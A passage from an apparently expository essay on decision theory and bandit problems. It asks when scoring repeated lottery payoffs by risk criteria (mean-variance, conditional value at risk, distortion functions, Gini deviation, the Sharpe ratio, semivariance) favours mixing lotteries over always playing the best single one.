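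The opposite happens with the plan from the last section that steers the running total along a path rising by 0.75 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, its total has a standard deviation of about 15, slightly less than the 16 for always playing cautious. But about half its payoffs come from the bold lottery, so the variance of its single payoffs is about 4.5, compared with 0.25 for always playing cautious. A penalty of 0.05 on the variance of single payoffs therefore favors always playing bold, which is worth 0.55 per round, over steering, which is worth about 0.51. The same penalty on the variance of the total strongly favored steering.

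### Only the proportions matter in the long run

Suppose a person plays bold in a share q of the rounds and cautious in the rest. After many rounds, the bold payoffs are about half 4s and half −2s, and the cautious ones about half 1s and half 0s. The distribution of all the payoffs is therefore close to a mixture of the two lotteries' distributions, with weights q and 1 − q.

This is true even if the person reacts to past payoffs, because the draws are independent. Their rule for choosing can change how often they play each lottery, but not its odds of paying each amount. If they play a lottery only a limited number of times, its share of the payoffs shrinks to zero as the total number of plays grows.

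Cassel and colleagues use this argument to prove that a policy that picks a lottery at random in each round, with fixed probabilities, is asymptotically optimal for every criterion they call stable. For lotteries with finitely many payoffs, stability only requires that small changes in those probabilities never make the score jump. *Concave Statistical Utility Maximization Bandits via Influence-Function Gradients* (Carrasco and Cholaquidis, 2026) proves a similar result.

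The result can fail when the score jumps. In an example from Cassel and colleagues, the score is the sum of two cutoffs, the payoffs at the 10% and 90% points of the distribution. One lottery pays between 0 and 1 a tenth of the time and between 5 and 50 otherwise, and the other always pays 5. Playing only the first lottery scores 1 + 45 = 46. Adding even a tiny share of sure 5s raises the lower cutoff from 1 to 5, but a larger share lowers the upper cutoff. The score approaches 50 as the share shrinks, then drops to 46 when the share reaches zero. No mixture with fixed proportions scores 50, but a person can reach it by taking the sure 5 only when payoffs of 1 or less would otherwise make up a tenth of all payoffs.

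### The convexity test

Write U(F) for the score of a payoff distribution F. The criterion is convex if, for any two distributions F and G and any share q,

U(qF + (1 − q)G) ≤ qU(F) + (1 − q)U(G).

The left-hand side is the score of someone who mixes the lotteries within the run, and the right-hand side is the average score of someone who tosses a weighted coin once and plays the chosen lottery throughout. Under a convex criterion, mixing is therefore no better than the single toss, which is no better than always playing the higher-scoring lottery.

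A weaker condition, quasi-convexity, is enough. A criterion is quasi-convex if a mixture of two distributions never scores higher than the better of the two. Cassel and colleagues show that if a stable criterion is quasi-convex, always choosing some single lottery is asymptotically optimal. With more than two lotteries, any mixture can be built by adding one lottery at a time, and no step can raise the score above that of the best lottery.

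"Convex" here describes how the score changes with the probabilities. A utility function that is convex in money makes a person seek risk, but people whose criterion is convex in the probabilities often dislike it. Wang and Wu (2022), in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, point out that variance also behaves one way when a person combines payoffs and the opposite way when they mix distributions, as the half-and-half portfolio and the coin toss showed earlier. *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* (2012) also distinguishes mixing distributions from diversifying a portfolio.

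**Mean minus variance.** The variance of a mixture is the average variance of the lotteries plus the variance of their means. For the example lotteries, this is

0.25 + 8.75q + 0.25q(1 − q).

The last term is positive only when the person mixes. At the usual border of 0.057, each lottery scores 0.486 and an equal mixture scores 0.482, so the person should still specialize.

**The average of the worst payoffs.** Mixing can do much more damage here. If the person averages the worst five sixths of the payoffs, both example lotteries score exactly 0.4. An equal mixture pays −2, 0, 1 and 4 equally often. Its worst five sixths contain all the −2s, 0s and 1s but only a third of the 4s, so it scores

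(0.25 × −2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.083 × 4) / 0.833 = 0.1.

Both criteria are convex because each is an ordinary average maximized over a reference number, which is the trial mean for variance and the kink for conditional value at risk. If the reference number is fixed, a mixture's score is exactly the weighted average of its parts' scores. When a lottery is scored alone, the number is chosen to maximize that lottery's score. A mixture is scored with one number for all its payoffs, so it can't score higher than the weighted average of its parts scored separately.

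Value at risk, the cutoff itself, is quasi-convex but not convex. At the 60% level, the cutoff is 4 for bold and 1 for cautious. A mixture with 90% bold has a cutoff of 4, which is more than the weighted average of 3.7 but no more than the cutoff for bold alone. The cutoff can jump as the proportions change, but Cassel and colleagues prove separately that some single lottery is always asymptotically optimal for it.

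### Short runs can still favor switching

One payoff has no spread around its own average, so in a single round the person should choose the lottery with the highest mean, however large the penalty on spread. Over two rounds, the best second choice can depend on the first payoff.

With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared deviations from the run's average, always playing cautious is best in the long run. But over two rounds, the best policy is to start bold, then stay bold after a win and turn cautious after a loss. It scores 1.1375, compared with 1.1 for always bold and 0.975 for always cautious. Staying bold after a win of 4 could bring another 4, which would leave no spread, while either cautious payoff would be far from 4.

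Vakili and Zhao give a similar two-round example with normal distributions. One lottery has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the other a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.1. The person minimizes the sum of squared deviations minus the total payoff. This difference is 1 if the person always chooses the first lottery, and about 0.66 if they start with the first and switch to the second after a payoff of at least 0.5.

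Cassel and colleagues prove that for smooth quasi-convex criteria, including mean-variance, the disadvantage per round of staying with the best single lottery over n rounds is at most a constant times (log n)/n.

### Distortion criteria

Buchak's formula gives a large family of criteria for single payoffs if we replace utilities with payoffs and r with a distortion function h, where h(0) = 0. The score is h(1) times the worst payoff, plus each improvement over it weighted by h of the chance of getting that improvement. With h(p) = p, the score is the mean, and h(p) = p² is Buchak's usual example. The average of the worst share α uses an h that is zero up to 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1. The family also includes pure measures of spread, because h can fall as p rises.

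*Preference-centric Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that if h is convex, no mixture scores higher than the best single lottery. A mixture's chance of exceeding any payoff level is the weighted average of the lotteries' chances. When h is convex, applying h to that average gives at most the weighted average of the lotteries' own h values, so mixing can't raise the score above that of the best lottery. With h(p) = p², for example, bold scores −0.5, cautious 0.25 and an equal mixture −0.44.

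They also prove that for any strictly concave h, there is some set of lotteries for which a mixture is best. Take h(p) = √p, which exaggerates small chances. A sure 1 scores 1. A lottery that pays 4 one time in sixteen and nothing otherwise also scores √(1/16) × 4 = 1. An equal mixture pays at least 1 with a chance of 17/32 and pays 4 with a chance of 1/32, so it scores

√(17/32) + 3√(1/32) = 1.26.

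The mixture's average payoff is 0.625, so this person gives up more than a third of a sure payoff for a few large wins among many zeros.

For this family, Wang and Wu give two conditions that are each equivalent to h being convex, provided h is continuous, strictly rising or strictly falling. The first is that more spread around the same mean never raises the score. The second is that no mixture of two lotteries ever beats the better one. So if a mixture ever beats both of its lotteries under a distortion criterion of this kind, more spread around the same mean must sometimes raise the score.

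In the special case of win-or-nothing lotteries, a lottery that pays 1 with chance s and 0 otherwise has a score of h(s). Tatlı and colleagues note that any increasing h then favors a single lottery, even if h is concave. A news site that uses such a criterion shows everyone the headline that 12% of visitors click, which avoids the mistake that a large variance penalty can cause.

You can't tell from a criterion's name alone whether it is cautious. A table in the conference version, *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (2025), gives conditional value at risk a concave h. When the numbers are payoffs, the criterion with that h averages the best outcomes, so maximizing it encourages risk. Minimizing it would be cautious if the numbers were losses.

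### Two opposite lotteries

Tatlı and colleagues' main example has two win-or-nothing lotteries, one with chance p of winning and the other with chance 1 − p. The person maximizes the Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between two independent draws and has h(p) = p(1 − p).

Suppose one lottery wins 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each has a spread of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An equal mixture of the two wins half the time and has a spread of 0.25, the highest possible. For any two lotteries that win with probabilities p and 1 − p, the equal mixture has a higher spread than either lottery, except at p = ½, where the two lotteries are identical.

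This criterion rewards spread but not winning. A person who prefers 1 to 0 should choose the 90% lottery every time. If they subtract the Gini deviation from the mean, h becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², the convex function from before. The lotteries then score 0.81 and 0.01, while the mixture scores 0.25. The example proves that a mixture can be best, but it gives a risk-averse person no reason to use one.

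Rewarding spread does not always lead to a mixture either. Someone who wants the highest possible variance from the example lotteries should always play bold, because its variance of 9 is higher than that of any mixture.

Tatlı and colleagues suggest two uses for criteria that reward spread. One is a trader whose position gains from large price movements in either direction. But the trader's profit is itself a payoff, so the trader can maximize average profit instead. The other is a security patrol that wants to be unpredictable. Unpredictability is a better reason to choose routes at random, but a criterion based only on the distribution of payoffs does not capture it. Alternating between two routes gives the same long-run distribution as choosing by coin toss, yet an attacker could easily predict the next route.

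A mixture can also help someone who wants their payoffs to match a particular distribution. Carrasco and Cholaquidis measure the mismatch by the average squared distance that payoffs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If someone can choose between a sure 1 and a sure 0 and wants 30% of the payoffs to be 1, they should choose the sure 1 in 30% of the rounds. As with a target for the average, they mix because neither lottery meets the target on its own.

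### Risk criteria that favor mixing

Cassel and colleagues report finding no known risk criterion that fails their convexity test. However, two common ways of measuring risk can fail it.

The first is the Sharpe ratio, which subtracts a required average r from the mean and divides the result by the standard deviation. Cassel and colleagues list it as quasi-convex, but this is only guaranteed if at least one lottery's mean reaches r. Let r = 2, and suppose one lottery pays 2 or 0 and another pays 2 or −4, each with equal chances. Both have a ratio of −1. An equal mixture has a mean of 0 and a variance of 6, so its ratio is −2/√6 ≈ −0.82, which is higher than either lottery's. When the mean is below r, a larger standard deviation raises the ratio, so maximizing it favors risk.

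The second is semivariance below the run's own average. It dislikes spread around a fixed mean, but can still favor a mixture. For the example lotteries, an equal mixture has a mean of 0.75 and a semivariance of

¼ × 2.75² + ¼ × 0.75² = 2.03.

This is less than 2.31, the average of bold's 4.5 and cautious's 0.125. With a penalty of 0.114, each lottery alone scores 0.486, while the equal mixture scores 0.518 and is the best policy. For each penalty between 0.091 and 0.154, the best policy is a mixture.

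Mixing helps because the cautious payoffs lower the run's average from 1 to 0.75. Each bold loss is then 2.75 below the average instead of 3. The cautious zeros are further below the average than they would be in an all-cautious run, but their squared deviations are small. This does not contradict Wang and Wu's result, because this criterion is not a distortion criterion.

It is doubtful whether the person should want this benefit, since it comes partly from lowering the standard they use to judge losses. If they measure shortfalls from a fixed level instead, the score is an ordinary average over single payoffs, so a mixture can't beat the better lottery.

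### What known odds settle

When the odds are known, a person can calculate the best proportions before the first round. For example, suppose they want to maximize the Gini deviation with two lotteries that win 90% and 20% of the time. They need an overall winning rate of 50%, so they should play the first lottery in three rounds out of seven. Any schedule with these proportions gives the same distribution in the long run, so they don't need to toss a coin. When the odds are unknown, they must learn the proportions as they play, and most of Tatlı and colleagues' work concerns algorithms for doing this.

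### When to judge payoffs one at a time

These criteria make the most sense when each payoff goes to a different person, as in the hospital example. They can also suit someone who dislikes fluctuations for their own sake, such as a household that spends each month's income as it arrives and cannot save or borrow.

Even then, the distribution of payoffs doesn't show how the payoffs were assigned or in what order they came. If a hospital gives one drug to half its patients and another drug to the rest, the distribution doesn't show whether the hospital assigned the drugs by lottery or gave the worse one to the poorer half. For the household, six bad months in a row may be much worse than six spread over several years, although the distribution is the same.

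The criteria are misleading for someone who keeps all the payoffs and cares about the total. With a penalty of 0.1 on the variance of single payoffs, the long-run advice is to play cautious no matter how many rounds there are. Over 1,000 rounds, this gives up 500 units on average to avoid the bold lottery, even though its total has only about a one in ten million chance of being lower. The criterion penalizes individual losses, but this person has little reason to care about each one because so many wins offset them.
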